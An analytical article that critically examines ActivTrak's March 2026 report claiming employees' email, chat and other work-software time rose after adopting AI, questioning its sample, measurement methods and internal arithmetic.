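# Does AI Adoption Intensify Work? ActivTrak's 2026 Data and the Wider Evidence

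## The March 2026 report and how the software measures work

ActivTrak, a company in Austin, Texas, sells software that monitors what people do on their work computers. On 11 March 2026 it published a report on the state of the workplace. Its most widely shared finding was that, after employees began using AI tools such as ChatGPT, they spent more time in email, chat and every other kind of work application the company measured. ActivTrak (2026) reported increases of 27% to 346%. Many forecasters had expected AI to save workers time. Whether it does that or adds to their work is still debated, and people often cite ActivTrak's figures in that debate.

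The Wall Street Journal ran the story the same day under the headline "AI Isn't Lightening Workloads. It's Making Them More Intense," according to ActivTrak's press page. Entrepreneur followed on 12 March and Fortune on 13 March. Cal Newport, the author of *Deep Work*, wrote about it on his blog on 16 March. By 19 March, ActivTrak was also listing coverage in Bloomberg, Forbes, Inc. and Time.

### Who was in the comparison

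The report draws on 443 million hours of computer activity from a full sample of 163,638 employees at 1,111 organizations, recorded from January 2023 to December 2025. Its before-and-after claim about AI rests on a smaller subset of adopters, 10,584 employees at 376 companies, or about 6.5% of the people and a third of the organizations. The subset averages 28 people per company, against 147 in the full sample. That is enough people to estimate an average, but the average describes only this subset, and ActivTrak does not explain how it chose these employees and left out their colleagues.

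ActivTrak's press release, *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), gives the size of the full dataset, 164,000 workers and 443 million hours, in its first paragraph. The comparison of users before and after they adopted AI covered only about a fifteenth as many workers, a figure the release gives in a footnote. Press coverage tended to use the larger figures. In Entrepreneur, Small's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) said the jump in email and chat came from an analysis of 164,000 workers. Landymore's *AI Is Forcing Employees to Work Harder Than Ever*, on Futurism, was more explicit and less accurate, saying that ActivTrak had examined all 164,000 for 180 days before and after they started using AI. ForkLog's *Study Reveals Increased Workload Following AI Adoption* applied the comparison to all 443 million hours. Newport's *Why Hasn't AI Made Work Easier?* also gave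 the 164,000 figure and praised the study for following individual users before and after adoption, which is fair praise but applies only to the smaller group.

In the Fortune article *AI promised supreme productivity, but it's actually straining workloads for employees*, Burleigh (2026) reported the 10,584 figure correctly but mistakenly wrote that time on "every job responsibility" had shot up. ActivTrak had measured time in categories of software.

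Several of these articles also quote a 9% fall in focus time alongside the rise in email. ActivTrak got the focus time figure by comparing AI users with non-users, and the report labels it as coming from the full sample.

ActivTrak set a separate day zero for each of the 10,584 employees, based on when that person took up AI, regardless of when their employer bought the licences. Two colleagues could therefore have day zeros a year apart. The company compared the 180 days before each employee's day zero with the 180 days after it.

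The report is less clear about what counts as day zero. Its glossary doesn't define adoption, so either a single visit to a chatbot or the start of a daily habit could qualify. ActivTrak currently counts a standalone tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini once the customer's account classifies it as a productive AI tool, but it detects AI features inside other websites only with a recent Windows version of the software, a browser extension and a paid add-on. If the March study counted only standalone tools, someone who had used the AI inside a design program like Figma for months would still have been classed as a non-user until they opened a tool like ChatGPT.

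### What the software records and what it misses

Employers install a small program, called the agent, on their staff's computers. It uses mouse movement, clicks and key presses to identify the active window, then records the application, window title, web address, start time and duration. ActivTrak says it does not log keystrokes, access cameras, record video, or read or count emails, though employers can pay extra for screenshots.

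The software does not count emails, which matters for interpreting the best-known number in the report. ActivTrak's reported increase in email time is an increase in minutes with a mail program in the foreground. The record would look the same whether an employee sent twice as many messages, sent the same number more slowly, or read an unusually long thread.

ActivTrak's *Active Time and Passive Time* explains that after two minutes without typing or clicking, the software switches from "active" to "passive" time, which it credits to whatever the person last had open. It stops counting after a second cut-off, set to five minutes by default, though the company's help pages are inconsistent about whether those five include the first two. The software therefore records a few minutes of productive time for someone who leaves a spreadsheet open and goes for coffee. ActivTrak concedes that it "cannot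 determine exactly" what a passive user is doing. Employers can change both cut-offs, so the software may count the same break differently at two companies.

ActivTrak labels time as productive or unproductive based on the program or website in use. According to its *Activity Classification*, the company classifies more than 90% of activity time automatically, using pooled customer data. Employers can override the result, even for individual teams, so Facebook can be productive for marketing and unproductive for engineers. The label doesn't measure the quality of the work or how much of it gets finished, so two hours in Word on a memo nobody needs count as two productive hours. An employee who solves a problem while out on a walk gets no productive time for it.

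The software doesn't record work on paper either. ActivTrak's *Setup Guide* for its calendar link says in-person and phone meetings "can't be detected by the ActivTrak Agent". Employers can connect staff calendars to fill some of the gaps, but ActivTrak's *Offline Meetings* says the time added this way doesn't count toward productive time or utilization. A researcher interviewed for *Digital Surveillance* (US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, September 2025) warned that monitoring tools in general can misread a worker's productivity when they leave out off-screen research, reading, thinking or mentoring. Some employees also inflate their recorded activity by tapping a key now and then while they read a book at lunch, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*.

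Gaps in what the software records do little harm to a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same size. If someone spends half an hour a day on the phone both before and after taking up AI, the software misses the same half hour in both periods, and the measured change is still right. The comparison becomes misleading if AI moves work onto the screen. Someone who used to walk over and ask a colleague, and who now asks a chatbot and messages the colleague the answer, appears busier without having done any more.

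### The measures, on one invented day

The report's glossary gives each measure a line or so, and ActivTrak's *Glossary* for customers shows how they nest inside one another. An invented insurance clerk makes them easier to follow. The clerk first touches the computer at 8:00 and last touches it at 16:45. In between come seven hours on screen, twenty minutes of them on news and shopping sites, and an hour and three-quarters away from it for lunch, some calls on a desk phone and a meeting down the corridor. (This ignores the few passive minutes at the start of each absence.)

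| Measure | What ActivTrak counts | The clerk's day |
|---|---|---|
| Workday | First to last activity on the computer, breaks included | 8 h 45 min |
| Total time | All time on screen | 7 h |
| Productive time | Time in applications and sites classed as productive | 6 h 40 min |
| Collaboration time | Productive time in meeting, chat and messaging software | 50 min |
| Multitasking time | Productive time around rapid switching between applications | 1 h 30 min |
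| Focus time | Productive time on one task, without switching or collaboration | 4 h 20 min |
| Focus efficiency | Focus time as a share of total time | 62% |
| Utilization | Productive time set against the employer's daily goal | 95% of a 7-hour goal |

Productive time is the sum of collaboration, multitasking and focus time, so one of these can rise only if another falls or the total grows. Under the default settings, email does not count as collaboration. A morning spent on email counts as focus time, or as multitasking if the worker keeps switching between email and other tasks.

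ActivTrak's software can also count focused work as multitasking. Under the default settings in its *Insights Data Glossary*, moving through three productive applications within a minute, such as from email to PowerPoint to Slack, triggers an "attention shift", and the software counts activity in the next three minutes as multitasking. An employee who copies a paragraph from a chatbot into a document and checks it against an email could trigger this, however hard they were concentrating. Simply using AI in a separate window may therefore cause some loss of recorded focus time.

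The clerk's utilization counts as "healthy", ActivTrak's word for productive hours close to the goal. The report's glossary has an X where the percentage defining "close" should be. The current defaults are a goal of seven hours and a band of 20% either side, so anything from 5 h 36 min to 8 h 24 min is healthy. Accounts opened before 6 November 2024 started with a goal of six hours. On some plans their band was 30%, which made the healthy range 4 h 12 min to 7 h 48 min. Eight productive hours are therefore healthy under the newer defaults and "overutilized" under the older ones. Employers can also change the goal and the band, so the label depends on their settings as well as the employee's hours.

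### Hours, intensity and workload

The Journal's headline refers to workload and intensity, but the underlying data are about time. All three can change independently. Workload is the amount of work a person is supposed to do or takes on, and intensity is how much effort goes into each hour. In a study of work intensity, Hunt and Pickard use the economist Francis Green's 2001 definition, which is the rate of physical or mental input to tasks during the working day. Green called this rate "intensive effort" and the hours worked "extensive effort".

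Suppose the clerk starts using AI and settles twelve claims a day, up from eight, in the same 6 h 40 min of productive time. The workload has grown by half. Intensity may have grown too, or AI may have taken over the tedious part and left the clerk calmer. The activity data could show no change. If instead a slow new claims system adds an hour at the screen and the clerk still settles eight claims, activity rises but the workload stays the same.

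ActivTrak bases its conclusion that "AI does not reduce workloads" on data about minutes, not tasks, and calls that data unambiguous. The data most directly measure hours at a computer. They also give some indication of intensity, since a day with more productive minutes between the first click and the last is in some sense denser, but a minute in Excel can be spent thinking hard or scrolling idly. They provide no evidence about workload, because the software doesn't count cases, assignments or deadlines.

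The same limit applies to ActivTrak's own explanation. Gabriela Mauch, who heads the company's research arm, the Productivity Lab, told the Journal in an interview that Small quotes that the capacity AI frees up "immediately gets repurposed into doing other work". She may well be right, but a log of windows cannot show that an hour was freed and then filled with other work. ActivTrak had also written in the report that there was "no evidence that AI frees capacity at this time".

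### What ActivTrak sells

ActivTrak makes its money from employers who want this kind of measurement. It closed 2025 with more than a million users and revenue up 26%, and its announcement of those results listed its coming research on AI among the year's "initiatives", alongside new software for analysing AI's impact. The report described an "AI Measurement Gap" between how widely employees use AI and how well their employers can measure its effects. ActivTrak wrote that closing this gap was the central challenge for leaders in 2026. Four weeks after the report, ActivTrak (2026) launched AI Insights, an add-on for measuring AI use and its effects, and cited the report in the launch announcement. *What 443M Hours of Work Data Tells Us About AI Adoption* (Altemus, 2026), a post on the company's blog, reviewed the findings and ended by promoting the coming dashboard.

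ActivTrak promises on its sales page, *AI Insights That Show the Real Impact on Work*, to show whether AI is improving performance, "not just increasing activity". The distinction is a good one, but readers cannot tell the two apart from the report's before-and-after comparison.

A reader commenting under Newport's post called it weak to rely on a vendor of monitoring software. The objection has some force, though not against the logs themselves. The software times windows automatically, without relying on anyone's memory or mood, and nothing suggests that the company tampered with the results. Its interest doesn't clearly favour the answer it got either, since a finding that AI saved everyone two hours a day would also have helped sell the software. A finding that AI made no measurable difference, or that computer activity is a poor guide to work, would have been harder to sell. The company's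 interest is more likely to have affected what it did with the logs. ActivTrak chose which comparison to publish, gave its results for the adopter subset as percentages without the underlying minutes, and called those results unambiguous in a report with no margins of error and no data for outsiders to re-analyse.

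## What rose after employees began using AI

ActivTrak reported that the 10,584 employees in its adopter subset spent 104% more time in email after they began using AI. Their time in chat and messaging applications rose by 145%, and their time in business-management tools by 94%. A Wall Street Journal passage that Newport quotes gives human-resources and accounting software as examples of these tools. Collaboration time rose by only 5%. The increases ranged from 27% to 346% across all the categories of work software that ActivTrak measured.

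No category fell, according to the report, but ActivTrak's press release describes increases in "nearly every category measured" in one place and in every category in another.

### How the comparison works

To make a before-and-after comparison, ActivTrak needed people whose computers it had monitored for long enough on both sides of day zero. ActivTrak reports that 80% of employees were using AI in 2025, which would be about 131,000 people in the full sample, so the subset holds roughly one AI user in twelve. Some of the others couldn't be included because, for example, they were already using ChatGPT when the records began in January 2023 and so have no "before" period. But 39% of AI users, around 51,000 people, had used it for at least 13 months in a row and so have a long "after" period, and ActivTrak doesn't explain what else it required of them.

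It also doesn't say whether people had to keep using AI to stay in the subset. About 9% of AI users recorded AI time in only one month. If the subset includes them, most of their "after" period is work without AI.

ActivTrak then had to date each person's adoption. If it used only the three years of records it describes, day zero must fall between about the end of June 2023 and the start of July 2025, to leave 180 days on either side. The company launched its automatic detection of AI tools in November 2023, but it could still have dated earlier adopters because, according to its help pages, the software applies a website's category to past visits as well as future ones. ActivTrak says its AI detection is accurate for more than 90% of tools. An employee who started on a tool it missed would have a day zero that is too late, and some of their AI use would count as "before".

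For each of the two periods, the software adds up each person's time by category, a group of applications and websites with the same purpose. For example, 25 minutes in Outlook and five in Gmail count as half an hour of email. Employers can add, rename and delete categories, and ActivTrak doesn't explain how it matched them across 376 companies.

The missing details matter most in the last step, comparing employees' time before and after they began using AI. ActivTrak doesn't state whether it compared daily averages or six-month totals. If a company hired someone who started using ChatGPT two months later, ActivTrak would have two months of records from before and six from after. Totals would show email, chat and everything else up by about 200%, even if every working day had been the same. Daily averages would show no change. ActivTrak may well have used daily averages, since its current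 AI dashboards divide minutes of AI use by the number of active days. It may also have left out employees like this one, but readers can't check either possibility.

The lack of margins of error is also a problem. With more than 10,000 people, chance differences between individuals should mostly cancel out, but differences between employers may not. If one large company moves all its employees to a new chat application, hundreds of people change their habits in the same month, and their data is closer to one observation than to hundreds. The number of companies, 376, is therefore a better guide to the amount of evidence than the number of people.

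### From percentages to minutes

Without the underlying minutes, we can't tell whether a doubling of email time was trivial or burdensome. The table converts each published percentage into daily minutes for two hypothetical starting points.

| What ActivTrak measured | Change | 10 minutes a day becomes | 1 hour a day becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | +104% | 20.4 min | 2 h 2 min |
| Chat and messaging | +145% | 24.5 min | 2 h 27 min |
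| Business-management tools | +94% | 19.4 min | 1 h 56 min |
| Collaboration time | +5% | 10.5 min | 1 h 3 min |
| Category with the smallest rise (unnamed) | +27% | 12.7 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Category with the largest rise (unnamed) | +346% | 44.6 min | 4 h 28 min |

ActivTrak published a typical number of minutes for only one of these measures, collaboration. The full sample averaged 39 minutes a day in 2023 and 52 in 2025. If the adopters started in that range, a 5% rise added two or three minutes a day.

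The 346% figure is the hardest to interpret, because ActivTrak doesn't name the category. The name doesn't appear in the report, the press release, Altemus's post or *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026), a summary on ActivTrak's blog. The category can't be email, chat or business management, since those have their own figures. According to a photo caption in Burleigh's article, however, AI users were spending up to 346% more time on daily tasks "from messaging to business management".

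An increase that large usually means a small starting point, such as two minutes a day rising to nine. Few people could go from one hour to four and a half. One candidate is time spent in AI tools, which ActivTrak's software records in a category called "AI Tools & Assistants". If people used these tools only a little before day zero and regularly afterward, that time could easily have more than quadrupled. This is a guess, but if it is right, the most dramatic number in the report means only that people spent more time in AI tools once they began using them regularly.

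### Two checks on the arithmetic

ActivTrak published enough figures to test whether its results are consistent with each other. The two calculations below use the company's figures, but it didn't make them itself. The minutes come from the full sample because ActivTrak gave none for the AI adopters.

**Chat and collaboration.** Under ActivTrak's default settings, collaboration time is chat and messaging plus meeting software. Chat rose by 145% and collaboration as a whole by 5%. Suppose that time in meetings stayed the same, so that all of the increase came from chat. If *c* is chat's share of collaboration time before adoption, then

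1.45 × *c* = 0.05, so *c* = 0.034.

Chat would have made up about 3.4% of collaboration time before adoption, or less than two of 52 minutes a day, and would have risen to a little over four minutes afterward. That is strangely little for people whose employers rely on Slack or Microsoft Teams. If meetings had also grown, chat's share would have to be even smaller.

A more serious problem arises if meeting software was one of the categories ActivTrak measured. The smallest rise in any category was 27%, so chat and meetings would each have risen by at least that much. Collaboration is the sum of the two, so it would also have risen by at least 27%, but ActivTrak reports a rise of 5%.

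One possible explanation is that ActivTrak left meeting software off its list of categories and that time in meetings fell. For example, someone who went from 10 minutes of chat and 40 of meetings to 24.5 minutes of chat and 28 of meetings would have 5% more collaboration time. People may have started settling things by message instead of by video call, or their employer may have moved from Zoom to Teams. ActivTrak gives Teams as an example of a chat application and Zoom as an example of meeting software, so a Teams call might count as chat. In either case, AI users would have spent about 30% less time in meeting software, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing decreased.

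The explanation may instead be how ActivTrak averaged the results. Suppose one employee goes from one minute of chat a day to four, and another stays at 60. Their individual increases are 300% and 0%, which average to 150%, but their combined chat time rises only 5%, from 61 minutes to 64. ActivTrak published almost exactly this pair of figures. Both could be correct if it averaged each person's percentage change for the categories but compared total minutes for collaboration. The 104% rise in email could likewise come from people who had hardly used email before, while the total time spent on it barely changed.

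The other check applies the smallest increase, 27%, to all productive time. In 2023 the full sample averaged 6 hours 17 minutes of productive time a day. If ActivTrak's categories covered all of that time and each grew by at least 27%, productive time would have risen by at least 1 hour 42 minutes, to at least 7 hours 59 minutes a day.

The average workday in 2025, from first click to last, was 8 hours 44 minutes. An adopter with that workday would have 45 minutes left for lunch, breaks, phone calls, in-person meetings and personal browsing. The total would have to be higher still, because the three categories that ActivTrak names rose by far more than 27%. The full sample, which mixes new adopters with everyone else, gained 19 minutes over three years. An extra hour and three-quarters of work a day would have been the most striking finding in the report, but ActivTrak doesn't give productive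 time for the subset.

The most likely explanation is that the categories covered only part of the day. If they added up to an hour and a half, a 27% rise would be a believable 24 minutes. But then the finding that no category fell would mean much less. ActivTrak names three categories, and its range implies at least two more. If word processing or spreadsheets weren't among them, time in those programs could have dropped by an hour without affecting the results. ActivTrak's software also leaves some activity uncategorised until an employer sorts it, and time spent on that activity could have fallen too.

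Comparing six-month totals or averaging individual percentages would also remove the contradiction, because neither figure converts directly into extra minutes per day. ActivTrak could make both checks unnecessary by publishing the average daily minutes in each category before and after adoption. Until it does, the direction of the change is more believable than its size, and "email up 104%" doesn't establish that a typical adopter's time on email doubled.

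### About three minutes a day in AI tools

The size of the increases is also odd because people spent so little time using AI. ActivTrak reports that AI tools took up 0.1% of total hours (time on screen) in 2023 and 0.8% in 2025. In 2025 employees averaged 6 hours 36 minutes of productive time a day, which was 95% of their screen time, so they were on screen for a little under seven hours. Daily time using AI did rise eightfold, as ActivTrak says, but only from about 24 seconds in 2023 to about 3 minutes 20 seconds in 2025.

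Even that may be slightly high, because the share ranges from 0.6% to 0.7% when ActivTrak breaks it down by company size. An overall average can't be higher than the average of every group in it, so the two results must cover different periods or weight people differently.

Most AI users (57%) spent less than 1% of their hours in AI tools, or about four minutes a day. Someone who used ChatGPT only on Fridays, for 20 minutes, would be in this group. An average across all users can still hide a few heavy ones.

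These figures come from the full sample. ActivTrak doesn't report how long the adopters spent in AI tools during their 180 days, but they were new to AI, so there is no particular reason to think they used it much more than everyone else. If an adopter had been spending half an hour a day on email, a 104% rise would add 31 minutes. That is about nine times as long as the average employee spent in AI tools, and it doesn't include the increases in chat and business software.

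AI could conceivably have caused email to double, because it can produce text much faster than people can deal with it. A sales representative might take two minutes to have ChatGPT write a message to forty customers and then spend the afternoon answering their replies. But for email to double across thousands of people, many of them would need to use AI this way, and the 57% who open it for a few minutes a day don't seem to. The increase could also have little to do with AI, for example if people tend to try ChatGPT just as they start a busier job.

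ActivTrak interpreted the data to mean that "high-performing employees" were adopting AI and doing more. Altemus also wrote on the company's blog that these employees use AI to take on more work. But the comparison didn't measure performance, so ActivTrak couldn't tell whether the adopters were high performers.

### AI inside the email program

Employees may have spent some of the extra email time using AI. If an employee asks Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to draft a reply inside Outlook, the open window is Outlook, so the time counts as email.

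ActivTrak could not separate the two when it wrote the report. More than two months later, in a product notice dated 29 May, ActivTrak (2026) still listed measurement of AI built into Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace as "coming soon". The feature went live on 12 November, according to Releasebot's *ActivTrak Release Notes* (2026), which republishes the company's announcements. In its announcement, ActivTrak explained that a team drafting with Gemini, Google's AI, inside Google Docs had not previously shown up as AI users, "because Google Docs isn't an AI tool". The same would apply to Gemini in Gmail.

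So people probably spent more than three minutes a day with AI in 2025. How much more is unknown, but Microsoft's AI tools had more users than any other company's in the March report, and Microsoft builds Copilot into programs that many offices use all day.

It also means that the before-and-after figures may mix AI time with other work. An employee might first open ChatGPT in the same week that their company rolls out Copilot, then start spending 20 minutes a day in Outlook getting Copilot to summarise long threads and fixing the replies it drafts. ActivTrak would record those extra 20 minutes as email, not AI use. ActivTrak described AI as an extra "layer" on top of existing work, but in a case like this its data couldn't separate the two.

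This can only be part of the explanation. People use an email assistant mainly to get through email faster, and time in Outlook would rise only if prompting and checking took longer than the reading and writing they replaced, or if people handled more messages as a result. The explanation also doesn't apply to people whose email program had no AI, and ActivTrak doesn't report how many of the 10,584 were in that group.

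### The "sweet spot"

ActivTrak reported that employees who spent 7–10% of their hours in AI tools, a range it called a "sweet spot", had the highest productivity of any group, at 95%. That is between 29 and 42 minutes of AI use on a day with just under seven hours of screen time. Only 3% of users were in that range. ActivTrak didn't conclude from its findings that people should use AI less.

The report doesn't define "productivity" in this passage. ActivTrak's closest standard measure is productivity efficiency, the share of screen time spent in applications classed as productive. The whole workforce also scored 95% on that measure, so the group in the sweet spot was about as productive as everybody else. Rounding could hide a difference of up to one percentage point, or about four minutes a day.

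The 95% could also refer to utilization. With the default goal of seven hours, that would be 6 hours 39 minutes of productive time, compared with an average of 6 hours 36 minutes for all employees in 2025. Under either meaning, the advantage of being in the sweet spot is only minutes.

Some of that small advantage may come from how the software counts productive time. If the March study counted only AI tools that employers had classed as productive, as ActivTrak's current dashboards do, every minute in an AI tool counted as productive. Someone who spends 8% of their screen time in ChatGPT and is productive for 94.6% of the rest would score 95% overall, whether or not ChatGPT helped them. This can't fully explain the advantage, because people who used AI even more should then have scored higher still, and ActivTrak reports that they scored lower, though it doesn't give their scores.

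A more basic problem is that ActivTrak compared different people. A financial analyst may spend half an hour a day in ChatGPT and almost all the rest in Excel, while a receptionist may have little use for AI and may read the news between visitors. The analyst will score higher, but giving the receptionist half an hour of ChatGPT a day won't change what the job involves. Cause and effect could also run the other way, if people who are already absorbed in their work find more uses for AI. The sweet spot is a correlation, so it doesn't show that moving someone into the 7–10% range would make them more productive.

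ActivTrak's advice to customers goes further than the evidence. *Benchmark Your Workforce* (2026), its guide to using the findings, says the benchmarks are "not a standard to hit or avoid", but then tells employers whose staff are at 7–10% to "scale best practices" and those above 10% to "watch for diminishing returns". "Diminishing returns" implies that the extra AI use lowers productivity, which the comparison can't establish. In Fortune (2026) that August, ActivTrak's chief executive made a similar argument about the heaviest users, warning that pushing everyone to the deepest level of AI use could lock them in where "productivity gains stall out".

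A better test would follow employees as their use of AI rose from, say, 2% of their hours to 8%, and compare them with colleagues in the same job who stayed at 2%. ActivTrak could try this with its three years of records, but for the sweet spot it has published only one percentage for one group.

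## What changed across the whole workforce from 2023 to 2025

Most of ActivTrak's other findings come from the full sample, which includes both AI users and non-users. ActivTrak published these findings in minutes as well as percentages.

| Daily average | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | 8 h 53 min | 8 h 44 min | −9 min |
| Productive time | 6 h 17 min | 6 h 36 min | +19 min |
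| Collaboration time | 39 min | 52 min | +13 min |
| Multitasking time | 1 h 23 min | 1 h 33 min | +10 min |
| Focus time | 4 h 15 min | 4 h 11 min | −4 min |
| Focus efficiency | 63% | 60% | −3 points |
| Average focus session | 14 min 23 s | 13 min 7 s | −76 s |
| Average productive session | 24 min 25 s | 27 min 30 s | +3 min 5 s |

(ActivTrak gives only the change in focus time. The two totals are what remains of productive time after subtracting collaboration and multitasking.)

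People also started earlier, at 7:48 on average instead of 8:02. Since the workday got shorter, their last activity must have come earlier as well, at about 16:32 on average instead of 16:55.

The two columns describe different groups of people. Dividing 443 million hours by 163,638 employees gives about 2,700 hours each, or roughly 400 days at the computer. Someone whose employer used the software for all three years would have closer to 700 days. Many people therefore joined or left the sample during that time, which can change the averages even if nobody's work habits changed.

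### A denser day

ActivTrak describes the workday as "denser", and a simple calculation supports this. Dividing productive minutes by the length of the workday gives:

- 2023: 377 ÷ 533 = 71%
- 2025: 396 ÷ 524 = 76%

In 2023, about 42 minutes of each hour between the first and last click went to productive applications. In 2025 it was about 45.

Productive time was 95% of screen time in both years. Other screen use, such as online shopping, stayed at about 20 minutes a day, so the extra minutes didn't come from there. Time away from the computer, however, fell from about 2 hours 16 minutes to 1 hour 47 minutes.

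Time away from the computer includes breaks, but also phone calls, paperwork and in-person meetings that the software misses. Most people who gave up half an hour of breaks would say their work had become more intense. But a team that moved a daily half-hour meeting from a conference room to Zoom would appear half an hour busier without giving up any breaks. The 13 extra minutes of collaboration may partly reflect meetings that moved online.

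Productive minutes measure neither output nor effort, although ActivTrak summed up the change as "more output in less time". Someone who starts scrolling through reports while eating lunch at their desk adds productive minutes without working any harder.

### Shorter stretches of focus

ActivTrak also concluded that "focus is eroding", but focus time fell by only four minutes a day, or less than 2%. Focus efficiency fell by more because it measures focus time as a share of screen time, which grew. If screen time had stayed at its 2023 level, the four-minute drop would have lowered focus efficiency by about one percentage point instead of three.

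The change in how people divided their focus time is clearer. The averages imply about 18 focus sessions a day in 2023 and 19 slightly shorter ones in 2025. Productive sessions, which only non-work activity interrupts, got longer over the same period. These figures suggest that people strayed from work less often but switched between work applications more.

Multitasking was higher in every quarter of 2025 than in any quarter of 2023 or 2024, according to ActivTrak's customer guide, so the rise was sustained. The change in behaviour may still be small. One burst of switching can count as three minutes of multitasking, so three or four more bursts a day could account for the full ten-minute rise.

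ActivTrak reports that AI users' focus time fell by 9%, or 23 minutes a day according to its press release, while non-users' focus time barely changed. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall average, which fell by four minutes. If 80% of employees lost 23 minutes and the rest lost nothing, the average would have fallen by about 18 minutes. Some of the gap could come from people moving between the groups, since 53% of employees used AI in 2023, but ActivTrak doesn't explain how it handled people who switched.

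### Weekend work

ActivTrak reported that productive time on Saturdays rose by 46%, from 3 hours 10 minutes to 4 hours 37 minutes "per worker". On Sundays it rose from 2 hours 30 minutes to 3 hours 58 minutes. If these averages covered everyone, the average employee would be working more than eight and a half hours every weekend, on top of a full week.

The weekend figures cover only what ActivTrak's customer guide calls "a subset of employees who work weekends". The March report doesn't give the size of that subset, but the previous edition, ActivTrak's *State of the Workplace* (2025), put it at 5% of employees in 2024, counting anyone who worked at least two hours on a weekend day. If 5% of employees worked on a typical Saturday in both 2023 and 2025, average Saturday work time across the whole workforce rose from about 10 minutes to 14.

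An average like this can also rise while weekend work falls. Suppose one person works one hour every Saturday and a colleague works five, for an average of three hours. If the first person stops, the average among those still working rises to five hours, although the total falls from six hours to five.

Time zones are another complication. ActivTrak notes that "edge cases around timezone conversion may exist" in its weekend start and end times, and the same problem could affect the hours. ActivTrak's *Product Update* (2026) says the software by default starts each new day at midnight in the time zone of the customer's account. When an engineer in India starts work on Monday morning for a company in Chicago, it is still Sunday evening in Chicago, so the first hours count as Sunday work. Customers couldn't switch to each employee's local time until 31 March 2026, and then only in early access.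 ActivTrak's researchers may have corrected for this. They used a separate single-time-zone sample for weekend work in the previous two editions, but don't list one in this edition.

US government time diaries show no similar jump from 2024 to 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *87 percent of full-time employed people worked on an average weekday* (2025) reports that graduates who worked on a weekend day averaged 4.16 hours in 2024. The bureau's *American Time Use Survey Summary* (2026) puts the 2025 average at 4.0 hours. This comparison would miss a rise between 2023 and 2024, and a government shutdown interrupted the survey for six weeks in late 2025.

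### Less overwork and more underuse

In ActivTrak's data, the share of employees at risk of burnout fell by 22%, to 5%. Overutilized employees, whose productive hours are well above their goal, fell from 12% to 7%, and those with healthy utilization rose from 66% to 75%. AI users also had 9% more healthy days than non-users. By contrast, Fortune (2026) followed ActivTrak's findings with a warning that workers who were getting more done with AI "could be burning themselves out", citing a study from the University of California, Berkeley.

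"Burnout risk" here means being overutilized for more than three-quarters of the year. It measures long hours, so it misses someone exhausted by six hours a day of difficult calls. The decline is good evidence that fewer people were far above their goals, but weak evidence about how they felt.

The share of employees at risk of "disengagement" rose from 19% to 23%. ActivTrak applies this label to people who are underutilized, meaning their productive hours are well below their goal, for more than three-quarters of the year. The label doesn't measure whether they care about their jobs.

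ActivTrak's explanation is that employers reduced overload without finding anything better for people to do with the time. In *The workforce risk that doesn’t show up in your engagement survey*, Altemus (2026) wrote that for disengaged employees "the problem isn't too much work. It's too little," and that they stay put in a "low-hire, low-fire" job market. She also repeated that AI "doesn't shrink work; it amplifies it". Both claims could be true of different people, but then AI's extra work would have largely missed nearly a quarter of the workforce.

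A simpler possibility is that many employees had slack to begin with. *New Research Indicates Large-Scale Employee Underperformance* (2025), an article from New York's society of accountants (NYSSCPA), reported ActivTrak's estimate that companies got 87% of the output they expected in May 2025. The estimate was based on digital activity from about 304,000 employees, so it reflects hours more than output, but it suggests that many people were below their goals. Under ActivTrak's current default settings, an employee whose productive time rises from 5 hours a day to 5 hours 40 minutes moves from underutilized to healthy. Their day is denser, but they may be no more overworked than before. This would explain why the share of underutilized employees fell from 22% to 18%.

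It wouldn't explain why chronic underuse rose, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. If 23% of employees were underutilized more than three-quarters of the time, they alone would put over 17% of the workforce in the underutilized category on an average day, leaving less than one percentage point for everyone else's underutilized days. ActivTrak may have calculated the shares differently, for example by giving someone who stayed two months the same weight in one figure as someone who stayed all year.

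Some of the change may also come from the higher default goal for accounts opened since November 2024. Under it, fewer people count as overutilized, and an employee with five productive hours a day counts as underutilized instead of healthy. As new customers joined, burnout risk could have fallen and disengagement risk risen without anyone changing their hours. This fits the timing, since most of the rise in disengagement risk came between 2024 and 2025. But the new goal alone would also have raised the overall share of underutilized employees, and that share fell. It is unclear whether ActivTrak applied one goal to everyone or used each employer's own.

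### Other explanations for the trends

The workday was getting shorter before most of these employees used AI. ActivTrak's *State of the Workplace* (2024) showed it falling from 9 hours 52 minutes in 2021 to 9 hours 5 minutes in 2023, a much larger drop than the nine minutes reported since. Healthy utilization reached 70% in 2024. In ActivTrak's *Employees Are More Productive, Working Shorter Days With Increased Efficiency* (2025), Mauch attributed healthier habits to "clearer expectations around remote work, core working hours and balanced workloads" and didn't credit AI. Those conditions could have kept improving in 2025.

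**Office-return policies** probably don't explain the rise in recorded collaboration and the fall in focus efficiency, because they should have had the opposite effect. Office-only employees averaged about 30 minutes of collaboration time a day, compared with 1 hour 13 minutes for remote-first employees, and had higher focus efficiency (64% against 56%). A shift toward remote work fits better, but about 30% of employees would have had to go from office-only to remote-first to produce the whole rise in collaboration. There was no such shift nationally. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2024) found that 35% of employed people did some work at home on the days they worked in 2023, and the share was the same in 2025. ActivTrak's customers could still have differed from the country as a whole.

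ActivTrak has studied the return to the office directly at only five companies, with 1,285 employees. After the companies tightened their policies in April 2024, start and end times moved by no more than ten minutes at four of them. Productivity rose at some and fell at others.

Hiring could matter more. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that US turnover was lower in 2025 than in previous years. Lower turnover means fewer new hires still learning the job, so average productive time could rise. If employers also left vacancies unfilled, the remaining staff would have had more messages to answer. Comparing teams that shrank with teams that stayed the same size would test this.

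**Which days ActivTrak counts in its averages** can also affect the trend. In an example from ActivTrak's *Insights Configuration*, an employee with 40 productive hours a week averages 8 hours a day over five days, but 6.7 if a brief weekend login counts as a sixth day. In December 2025, ActivTrak (2025) began excluding weekends and approved leave from the averages of customers who connect their HR systems. The change also applied to past data, so it didn't necessarily create a false trend, but ActivTrak doesn't say which method it used for the March report.

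Changes in the customer base may be the most important thing to check. In the March report, 64% of employees in education were at risk of disengagement, compared with 14% in insurance. If education workers had replaced insurance workers in 8% of the sample, the overall rate would have risen by four points, the entire reported increase.

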